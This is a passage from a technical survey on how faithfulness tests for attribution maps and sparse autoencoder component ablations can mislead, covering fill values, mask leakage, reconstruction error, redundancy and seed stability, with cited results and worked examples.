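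*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image instead of deleting pixels, then measures how far accuracy falls. The edited images stay close to the originals, but the test measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of deleting pixels. The plain gradient unsurprisingly did best, since it is the direction in which a small change alters the output fastest.

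The problem also arises when researchers edit a network's internal features. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) removed parts of a scene description, generated new feature vectors from the rest, and gave these to six detectors. As a control, they removed the same number of parts at random. This moved the features about as far as the original removal did but changed the detectors' scores much less, so the unusualness of the new features alone could not explain the original effect. Tests that remove components from a feature vector also need such a control, because the edited vector can differ from the later layers' usual inputs as much as an edited photograph differs from the whole network's.

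### The shape of the deleted region reveals the class

If an attribution map traces the outline of a dog, deleting its top-ranked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks showing which pixels a method would delete. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A network retrained on images with pixels deleted can therefore use the shape of the hole to classify them, which keeps its accuracy high and makes a good map look bad.

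Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the edited image, C is the class and M is the mask. The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third cancels the second if the mask can't be inferred from the edited image. With a fixed fill, a small network could identify the deleted pixels almost perfectly, so the third term was close to zero and didn't cancel the second.

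ROAD replaces each deleted pixel with an average of its neighbours, which makes the deleted pixels much harder to pick out. Their pattern therefore reveals less about the class, but it can still reveal some, and the method works only on images. In tests that delete components instead of pixels, this problem matters only if researchers train a new classifier on the edited activations, because that classifier could learn the class from which components are missing.

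### One fine-tuning for every method

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both faults by deleting regions that don't depend on the map. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the network once on its training images, with one random patch blanked out in half of them.
2. Divide a test image into 16 patches, blank out each one in turn, and record how far the class logit falls.
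3. Add up the map's scores within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in the logit, and average it over all test images.

After the first step, an image with one missing patch is no longer unusual for the network. The choice of patch is independent of the class, so the mask carries no information about the class (I(C; M) = 0). The choice is also independent of the attribution method, so one fine-tuned network can be used to test every method. ROAR needs new networks for each method because each method's maps determine which pixels are removed from the training images. Hesse and colleagues compared 23 methods. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours. Networks designed to be explainable, including a B-cos network, had better maps than standard ones. Signed scores often did better than absolute values.

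The score ignores differences within a patch. Because the test deletes one patch at a time, two redundant patches can both look unimportant. It also tests the fine-tuned network, not the original. Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy, which went from 76.12% to 76.92%, but attributions may change even when accuracy doesn't. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that fine-tuning a vision transformer changed measures of its attribution maps about as much as pruning at least 70% of its weights did.

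The design would work well for components, because one could fine-tune the later layers once with random components removed. However, the results would then describe the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

### The fill value changes the result

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the usual practice as filling with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Neither fill is neutral, because black can itself be evidence, for example of night, and a blurred dog may still be recognisable. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) mentions that a fill can also favour methods that use the same value as their baseline.

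Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared fills on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Three of their methods were Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activation maps by their gradients, its variant HiResCAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers. The deletion AUCs, where lower is better, were:

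| Fill | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Filling deleted pixels with black makes every method look about as bad as a random deletion order. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, which hides patches from the transformer's attention, so no fill is needed. It separates the methods well but works only on transformers.

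The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the fill. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every row, and the gaps between them are within the margin of error. The fill changes how far the methods score from random. Black's weak separation from random may come largely from the value used, which was far darker than anything in the scans. Filling with the darkest value present in the scans restored most of the separation without extra computation. The network was right on only 57% of 116 test scans, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Deleting a sparse autoencoder component also requires a replacement value, and zero is only one option.

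### Deletion and insertion rank methods differently

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores for nine ways of explaining bird classifications. A B-cos transformer came second on deletion but last on insertion, where it scored 36.9 and the next lowest score was 53.7. Most of the nine methods come with their own network, so differences between networks could account for some of this conflict, but it also appears when the networks are the same. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that Integrated Gradients did best of ten methods when the most important pixels were deleted first and worst when the least important were deleted first, which amounts to an insertion test run backwards. Nielsen and colleagues also called the two tests' results contradictory.

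Rong and colleagues traced much of the conflict to the fill. With a fixed fill, the rankings from the two orders had almost no correlation (−0.01). With ROAD's neighbour averages, the correlation rose to 0.58 without retraining and 0.61 with it. The MRI results fit this explanation, since Grad-CAM came first or joint first on both tests when Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking. The two tests usually use different fills, which probably makes the conflict worse.

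ROAD's repair therefore helps here too, but again only for images. Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement between the two tests is desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding the most important ones. The tests can also disagree on components, even without artefacts, because one measures necessity and the other sufficiency, as the three-component example showed.

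### A deliberately wrong map can score well

Some tests multiply the image by the map, so that low-scoring pixels go dark, and check whether the network still recognises the object. Average Drop is the average percentage of confidence lost, and Average Increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a map called Fake-CAM to expose the weakness of both metrics. It gives every pixel a score of 1 except the top left one, which gets 0, so the masked image is almost identical to the original. On VGG-16, an older image classifier, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for the best real method.

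Fake-CAM scored poorly on the deletion test, as it should. Its deletion AUC on VGG-16 was 32.87, while no real method scored above 11.59. The insertion test was less reliable. Fake-CAM came last on five of the six networks, but on VGG-16 it beat three of the five real methods.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three numbers: one minus the Average Drop, one minus the map's average brightness, and the similarity between the original map and one recomputed on the masked image. Fake-CAM scores close to zero because its map is almost entirely bright. However, a broad map lowers the ADCC score even if the network uses the whole image.

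ADCC can still give an uninformative map a high score. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues built HalfCAM, which gives every pixel 0.5 except for one 0 and one 1. A photograph at half brightness is still easy to recognise. If the network loses no confidence and the map stays the same, ADCC is 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75. The real methods that Poppi and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 scored 0.75 to 0.78. ROAD correctly gave HalfCAM a low score. Domeniconi and colleagues also trained networks to recognise shapes on unrelated backgrounds, where the right map is known. Of all the metrics, Average Drop tracked map quality worst, so they replace it in ADCC with ROAD, which takes more computation. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) drops both Average Drop and Average Increase and keeps deletion and insertion as imperfect measures.

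A map can also score highly because it was optimised for the test, which does not make the map wrong. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps that maximise the insertion AUC. The maps also did well on other measures, but their insertion score is not independent evidence of their quality.

Fake-CAM's trick wouldn't work in a component deletion test, because equal scores would only make the deletion order arbitrary. But it would work in any test that rewards preserving the output without limiting the number of components kept.

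### Confidence differs between networks

Suppose two networks assign "St Bernard" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to an intact photograph, and each loses half of its confidence on average over a deletion test. Their AUCs are 0.45 and 0.30. The second network's attribution map looks better because its AUC is lower, although the two maps are equally good. *Keeping Parts Honest* divides the AUC by the confidence on the intact image, which gives 0.5 for both.

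Comparing deletion AUCs between networks can mislead if one network is more fragile than the other. Zhang found that pruned vision transformers had lower deletion AUCs than the original, which would normally mean better attribution maps. But the pruned networks also lost more confidence when pixels were deleted in random order. Comparing each map with a random deletion order on the same image and network corrects for this, but it requires a second series of runs.

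*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows why a random baseline is worth computing. On images of semiconductor wafers, the heatmap for a DenseNet-121 had a deletion AUC of 0.544, where lower is better. Deleting pixels in random order scored 0.508, so the heatmap did worse than chance.

Hesse and colleagues' score avoids the problem in another way. It depends on which patch matters most, and multiplying all of a network's outputs by a constant doesn't change that. Component tests have the same problem, so raw AUCs from two CLIP models with different typical similarities can't show which model's scores are more faithful.

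### Cumulative curves can miss the difference from random maps

Deletion tests remove pixels cumulatively, so the model's output can reach its floor before the less important pixels affect the result. Wu and colleagues deleted pixels from a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, following two real attribution maps and a random one. With each map, the first 30% of deletions lowered a vision transformer's confidence by more than 0.9 and the rest changed it little, so the three maps got similar scores. Across three image datasets and three transformers, random maps also matched or beat some of the real methods on the cumulative metrics.

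Their alternative, SaCo, removes groups of pixels separately. One sorts the pixels by score into K equal groups, usually ten, replaces one group at a time with the image's average, and records the fall in confidence. Then one compares every pair of groups:

F = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the total score of the higher-scoring group in the pair and sⱼ is that of the other. The sign is plus if the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a fall, and minus otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and cause falls of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group causes a larger fall than either of the others, which adds 0.3 and 0.5, but the second causes a smaller fall than the third, which subtracts 0.2. The result is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. A perfect order gives 1, and random maps average 0.

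SaCo still uses a fixed fill, and removing one group at a time can miss redundant evidence. The number of groups can also change how SaCo ranks methods. With five groups, Partial LRP scored higher than ATTCAT (0.46 versus 0.32), but with twenty it scored lower (0.23 versus 0.36).

Results from 2026 suggest that cumulative curves don't always fail on vision transformers. In the wafer study, an attention-based map for a small transformer had a deletion AUC of 0.221, far below the 0.480 for a random order. In the MRI study, the curves failed with an extreme black fill but worked with attention masking. The fault seems to depend largely on how quickly the edits ruin the image. A component curve can also flatten early if the first few removals push the output to its floor, so some removals are worth measuring separately.

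### Better scores don't reliably mean more useful maps

People often want saliency maps to help them anticipate what a classifier will do. Colin and colleagues tested whether the maps help with this, using 1,150 participants. During training, participants saw images with the classifier's predictions, and some also saw saliency maps. All participants then predicted the classifier's answers on new images, without maps. The researchers calculated a method's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of participants who trained with its maps by the accuracy of those who trained without any.

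In the first of three tasks, the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. The second involved leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier got wrong. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the first task, 1.10 on the second and 0.90 on the third. None of the six methods scored above 1.00 on the ImageNet task, so the maps didn't help there. None of the faithfulness metrics Colin and colleagues examined seemed to predict when a method would help. How complex a map looked and how hard it was to tell what it highlighted predicted failure better.

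One possible reason is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that deletion and insertion don't check whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. This is true of the usual procedure, which tracks only one class, but the tests still reward class-specific information. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion AUC worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order.

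Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful and of no use to anyone. The findings on usefulness therefore don't show that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness. Like pixel-deletion tests, component tests don't involve people, so a good deletion AUC is no evidence that a list of components would help someone predict the classifier's next mistake.

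## What removing a component does to the network

Setting a component to zero and running the rest of the network again gives the exact change in output, without the approximation error of Act×Grad. The result can still mislead because it depends on the value that replaces the activation, how the reconstruction error ε is handled, whether other components carry the same information, and which SAE supplied the components.

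### Which value to put in its place

Zero is the natural replacement for an SAE component because the component is usually zero. In the CLIP SAE of Dreyer and colleagues, nearly all of the 30,000 components are zero on any given image, so the later layers often receive vectors without the muzzle component. But they may never receive a vector that contains everything else about a St Bernard's head and no muzzle, so setting only that component to zero may give them an off-distribution input.

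An experiment on a language model suggests that combinations of components are the larger problem. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved a real activation vector step by step towards various targets and recorded where the model's response changed fastest. This happened at around step 41 for real activation vectors and their SAE reconstructions, but at around step 52 for random vectors. Vectors that the researchers assembled from SAE components behaved less like real ones, mostly because of how they chose the components rather than because of reconstruction error. Removing a component is therefore probably riskiest when it nearly always appears together with the components that remain.

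*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation, which sets an activation to its average over a dataset. If a component is active on 1% of images with an activation of 5, its mean is 0.05, so mean ablation is almost the same as setting it to zero. If it is active on half of the images with an activation of 4, its mean is 2, a value it may never take. Setting all 30,000 components to their means would switch them all on slightly, which a TopK encoder can't do. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats three objections from earlier work: mean ablation can push a model off-distribution, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model relies on. The researchers used it anyway. They found that activation patching made good scores easier to get but produced less satisfying circuits (sets of parts that carry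 out a task).

Resampling replaces a component's activation with its value on another image. A rare component has an activation of zero on nearly all images, so resampling from a random image usually amounts to zero ablation. Resampling from another St Bernard photograph instead tests whether the strength of the muzzle component on this photograph matters, given what is typical of the breed.

The choice matters most for activations that are never zero in normal use. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, show how much, although they replaced whole tokens and not SAE components. Their subject was register tokens, extra vectors that some DINO models process alongside the patches and the class token. A register represents no particular part of the image. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers after every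 block and measured how often a linear classifier could then name the ImageNet class from the class token:

| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zero | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Average over a dataset | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

The last three rows show that the model needs plausible values in the registers, but those values hardly have to come from the image being classified. Testing only with zeros would make the registers look indispensable. In DINOv3, the three plausible replacements also left the patch vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.998, compared with 0.584 after zeroing. Image-specific information in the registers therefore seems to have had little influence on the patches. Replacing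 a component with its average can still be as damaging as zeroing it. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its average, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zero, because the classifier then received nothing specific to the image.

Setting a sparse component to zero should distort its measured effect much less, because the component is usually inactive when the later layers run. The warning does apply to components that are active on every image, like those that caused the sudden collapse in FaCT. For these, it helps to measure the effect of setting the component to zero and of setting it to its mean. If zero lowers the output a lot and the mean doesn't, the network depends on the component, but the component explains little about why the network recognised this particular dog.

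Subtraction may also have an unusually large effect in itself. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved activation vectors by fixed distances in various directions. The output changed more when the direction included the negative of the original vector. They connect this with an earlier observation that removing a component has a much greater effect than doubling it. A fair control for an ablation should therefore also remove something from the vector, such as another active component of similar size, rather than add a random direction.

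### What to do with the reconstruction error

Suppose one sets a component to zero, passes the decoder's output to the later layers, and compares the result with the output of the untouched network. The difference combines the effect of removing the component with the effect of losing ε. There are two ways to separate them. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one:

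Rⱼ = y(x̂) − y(x̂ − aⱼvⱼ)

The alternative is the ablation effect as defined earlier, which keeps ε in place, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). This is the same as subtracting the component from the real activation vector, which is how *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes its ablations:

Rⱼ = y(x) − y(x − aⱼvⱼ)

The earlier three-component example shows the difference. With a reconstruction error of length 2, perpendicular to everything else, the full output is 0.555, while the reconstruction alone gives 0.667. The ablation effects are:

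| Comparison | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reconstruction with the original output | 0.130 | 0.197 | −0.340 |
| Edited with unedited reconstruction | 0.242 | 0.309 | −0.228 |
| Error kept in place | 0.208 | 0.288 | −0.112 |

The naive comparison in the first row lowers every effect by 0.112, the change in output caused by losing ε. This doesn't affect the ranking of components on one image, but it can change the signs of their effects. For example, an inactive component would score −0.112 even though removing it changes nothing. The shift also differs between images, so averaging each component's effect over the images where it is active can distort comparisons between components.

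Comparing reconstructions with and without the component removes the shift caused by reconstruction error, but it measures effects in a network that runs on altered vectors. If the reconstruction has changed the prediction from "St Bernard" to "Newfoundland", the measured effects explain "Newfoundland". Keeping the reconstruction error ε avoids this because the comparison starts from the real prediction. But ε may contain some of what the component represents. For example, if a sparsity penalty has shrunk the muzzle activation from 4 to 3, the missing quarter stays in ε when the component is removed, so the measured effect is too small.

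Whether this matters depends on how much of the network's evidence ends up in ε. Little of it did in one set of language-model experiments on subject-verb agreement, where Marks and colleagues found that removing a few components eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with every SAE's error left in place. But part of ε is systematic. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They checked that shrunken activations were not the main reason. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same text as smaller ones. If vision models behave similarly, a list of components will be least complete on certain kinds of image, and a bigger SAE may not fix that.

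The reported damage to CLIP depends on the measure and on which vectors are replaced. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists TopK SAEs at 11 layers that explained only 68–83% of the variance, yet replacing the activations with reconstructions left the loss at 6.762 in every case. Setting the activations to zero raised it only to 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. By this measure, the intact model was barely better than guessing, probably because the calculation used cosine similarities without the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies them. The average loss can also stay the same when many predictions change, and Chatzoudis and colleagues found that a similar replacement lowered accuracy by about 20 points. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), which used transcoders rather than SAEs,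 reports that replacing CLIP's class token left accuracy nearly the same or slightly higher, whereas with patch vectors the accuracy depended on which layers were replaced.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In early 2024, replacing a GPT-2 activation vector with its SAE reconstruction was found to change the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance, suggesting that reconstruction errors do more harm than their size implies. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result but questioned the comparison, because real activation vectors differ mainly along certain directions, which a random direction mostly misses. They instead moved the original vector the same distance along the difference between two other activation vectors. The predictions then generally changed about as much as they did with the SAE reconstruction.

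Engels and colleagues summarise this follow-up as showing that the effect disappears. Lee and Heimersheim are more careful, since the match was good in layer 6 but varied considerably between layers. Their result makes SAE errors look less strange, but an error that changes the output as much as a realistic change of the same size still has an effect that the components don't account for. Engels and colleagues also split the error into the part they could predict linearly and the rest, and both parts increased the model's loss in proportion to their size.

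Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a certificate that an SAE preserves enough of a language model's behaviour. Leaving aside allowances for limited test data, it rests on the inequality

R(M) ≤ R(h) + g + Δη

R(M) is the original model's average loss, and R(h) is its loss when it runs on reconstructions from a fixed pool of components collected on a separate set of texts. The gap g is the average difference in loss that reconstruction causes, η is the share of new texts that need a component outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the right-hand side is 6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 × 0.0029 = 7.17 bits. The certificate is meaningful because 7.17 is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing evenly among all possible tokens. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the right-hand side was above 16.97, so no amount of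 test data could have produced a meaningful certificate. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2.

A layer can pass without closely reproducing the original model's predictions. Even at layer 30, the model running on reconstructions (without the restriction to a pool) chose the same next token as the original only 67% of the time. The certificate can rule out a layer where the SAE loses too much. It can't validate an attribution score, because it applies to the reconstruction as a whole and stays the same however one divides credit among the components.

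### Components that cover for one another

A component can matter and still have almost no ablation effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from June 2026, gives a clear example of small effects. The classifier was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The SAE had 8,192 components and covered 49 positions in the last block of features. Sharma chose eight components that responded to recognisable things, such as landing gear or fuselage windows, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active. The averages were:

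| Intervention | Fall in the true class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Component set to zero at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Component set to zero at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Patch blurred in the image | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| 3 × 3 patches blurred around it | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| 3 × 3 patches blurred elsewhere | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several components and positions, which seems right, but this does not imply that other components compensated whenever one was removed. After the SAE's layer, the network only averages over the positions and applies the classifier, which in the standard ConvNeXt design consists of a normalisation and a linear layer. Components have little opportunity to interact in these steps, as in CLIP's last step. Each of the eight components probably supplied only a small part of the logit, and about 46 removals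 of that size would be needed to match the fall from blurring the larger region. Blurring also acts on the image itself, so it can alter every component in the region at once, and removing a single component should not be expected to have as large an effect.

Sharma picked the eight components for their appearance, and they were not the ones with the highest attribution scores. The study therefore doesn't show that removing the top-ranked components would have no effect. The count of changed predictions is also a coarse measure, like accuracy.

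Removing components as a group can tell many small contributions apart from true redundancy. For a group S, let R_S be the fall in output when all its members are at zero, and compare it with the sum of the individual effects:

I_S = R_S − Σ Rⱼ over j in S

If ten components each contribute 0.01 independently, R_S is 0.10 and I_S is zero. If either the muzzle or the coat pattern alone can keep the St Bernard similarity at 0.30, removing just one has no effect because the other compensates. If removing both then lowers the similarity to 0.12, R_S and I_S are both 0.18.

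Redundancy can arise inside the SAE when several components have similar directions. Suppose one component represents muzzles seen from the front and another represents muzzles seen from the side. Their directions have a cosine of 0.8, and both have an activation of 3. Together they contribute 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 along the first component's direction. Removing the first component leaves 2.4, or 44% of the original amount. Redundancy can also arise later in the network, for instance when a later SAE selects a component that it didn't select before the removal.

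In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) remove SAE components in groups, because a concept may reappear through a related component after one is removed. They put the SAE on the CLIP image encoder of a vision-language model and group components whose activations, weighted by the model's attention, rise and fall together over the words of the answer. In one caption they found four such groups, and removing each one deleted only the matching part of the caption. In another case, the model said that an elderly person with a walker was sitting. When they removed the components for wheelchairs and sitting, the answer changed to standing. These case studies show that group removal can work, but not how often it does or how it compares with removing random groups.

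Finding the right groups to remove is difficult. With 64 active components there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 sets of three, so testing them all soon becomes impractical in an early layer. Grouping components by direction or by shared activity leaves fewer sets to test, but it could miss a pair like the muzzle and the coat pattern, which look nothing alike. A deletion test also removes groups, but if it ranks components by their individual effects, redundant components end up near the bottom and a short test never reaches them. Shapley values avoid this problem because they also count what a component adds when its substitute is absent.

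Removing a larger group of components does more damage whatever the group contains, so the effect should be compared with a control. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares each set with the same number of random components. The random components should be active, as in a deletion test, and have a similar total size to the set. In the aircraft study, zeroing a random component changed the logit by 0.000 on average, perhaps because most of the random components were inactive.

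Work on circuits in language models offers a check for missing substitutes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines two measures for a chosen set C, similar to sufficiency and comprehensiveness but rescaled:

faithfulness = [y(only C kept) − y(nothing kept)] / [y(everything kept) − y(nothing kept)]

completeness = [y(C removed) − y(nothing kept)] / [y(everything kept) − y(nothing kept)]

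The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. (Integrated Gradients has an unrelated property also called completeness.) Suppose the St Bernard similarity is 0.30 with all components, 0.10 with none, and 0.28 with the muzzle alone. The muzzle then has a faithfulness of 0.9. But if removing it leaves the similarity at 0.30, its completeness is 1, the worst result in this example, because the remaining components can produce the same similarity without it. If removing the coat pattern as well lowers the similarity to 0.12, the completeness of the two together is (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.1.

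A component may have a substitute in one photograph but not in another, so the effect of removing it can vary between photographs. Hoang and colleagues removed the same components from the language model Gemma-2-2B on many different prompts and recorded how all the output logits changed. The changes rarely had a consistent direction. Components linked to copying or following a rule had especially scattered effects, as expected if what they do depends on the word being copied. An average ablation effect can therefore describe a component poorly even when every measurement is exact.

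### Whether another SAE would give the same answer

All of these effects depend on the directions that one SAE happened to learn. In the three-component example without reconstruction error, components 1 and 2 add up to the vector (1, 2, 0). A different SAE might have a single direction that points exactly along this vector, with an activation of 2.236. Removing that component lowers the output from 0.667 to zero, whereas the effects of the two original components are 0.242 and 0.309. The network, the image and the activation vector are the same and every score is exact, so the scores differ only because the two SAEs divide the vector into different parts.

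In language models, SAEs trained on the same data often learn different components. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 components on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the components were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity.

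The components that matter most may be more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 components. They counted a component as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a component reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and SAE size, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues then compared removing components that nearly always reappeared with removing four times as many that almost never did, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the stable components harmed the model's predictions much more.

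The directions of the unstable components changed from seed to seed, but together the components covered much the same part of the activation space. Different SAEs seem to divide that region differently, as in the three-component example, where removing components 1 and 2 together has exactly the same effect as removing the single component of the other SAE. The effects of removing groups of components should therefore be more consistent across SAEs than the effects of removing individual components.

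The test in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* could check this in an image encoder. It compares the effects of removing matched components from two SAEs. Because a component in the first SAE may correspond to several in the second, the paper also approximates it with a weighted sum of the second SAE's components. Comparing effects is a stricter test than comparing the components' directions, because two directions can be close and still affect later layers differently.

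Even within a single SAE, a component can also be active for one input and inactive for a very similar one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked whether components of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active when a text was reworded without changing its meaning. For rare components, the chance of staying active fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Those that had barely made the top k dropped out most often. Increasing k is the obvious way to shrink ε, and it did improve the reconstruction over this range, but it also made rare components less dependable. Ablating a component of a vision model's SAE could likewise have a clear effect for one photograph and none for a nearly identical one, because the component missed the top k in the second.

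Random dictionaries are a harsher control. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of partly random SAEs on language models. One kept its decoder directions at random values, one kept its encoder at random values, and the "soft-frozen" one could adjust its directions but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Besides interpretability, they tested whether transferring components from one word to another could change one fact without changing others. Moving components from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

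This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may appear. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves 36% of its squared length free to be learned. When Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.95, the score fell to 0.68. It was about 0.56 with completely random decoder directions, and an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5. Learned directions therefore help with editing. At a later layer and in Llama-3-8B, all the SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so we can learn little from the ties there. The experiment does show that an SAE can get a good editing score with directions that remain mostly random.

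The same concern applies to attribution. One can correctly rank any set of directions, even random ones, by their exact ablation effects. A good deletion AUC therefore shows only that the ranking is correct, not that the network uses those directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their partly random SAEs on the same data as the SAE under study and running the same tests on all of them. Deletion tests would also need to account for how much of the activation vector each SAE explains. Random directions leave more of it in the reconstruction error ε, so if ε stays in place, removing components may lower the output less because there is less to remove.

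For CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs only by looking at the images that activated their components. Some trained components in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They did not compare the effects of removing components, so the images can't show whether we learn more about CLIP's predictions by removing a trained component than by removing an untrained one.

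## Tests against measured and known effects

A deletion curve combines many removals into one number. If that number is poor, it is hard to tell whether the scores were wrong in size, direction, or both. Researchers can learn more by measuring each component's effect separately, or by editing an input in a known way and checking whether the scores change accordingly. Some would replace deletion with a check that the scores add up to the model's output.

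### Size and sign

The most detailed comparison of SAE scores with measured effects used a language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, with an SAE of 32,768 components at layer 7. They studied 116 components that were active on at least 5% of the sentences and had a non-zero weight in a linear probe for positive reviews. They also trained a small neural network as a second probe, because SHAP and the gradient methods can't give different results for a linear one.

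For the neural probe, the methods gave the largest scores to broadly the same components. The rank correlation was 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and activation times gradient, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and activation times gradient.

To measure the effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised one component's activation at a time, in proportion to its usual strength. They recorded how much GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful" changed from its value with the SAE's unedited reconstruction. The size column below gives the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute changes. The sign column gives the correlation between the signed scores and the signed changes. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

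| Probe | Score, averaged over 2,000 sentences | Size | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Activation times gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Components with large scores tended to have slightly larger effects, but the sign of a score did not predict the direction of the effect. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. They explain the same probe relative to the same reference data, so they can share errors.

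The poor results on sign have a simpler explanation than a failure of SHAP, however. For the linear probe, the average score of component j is

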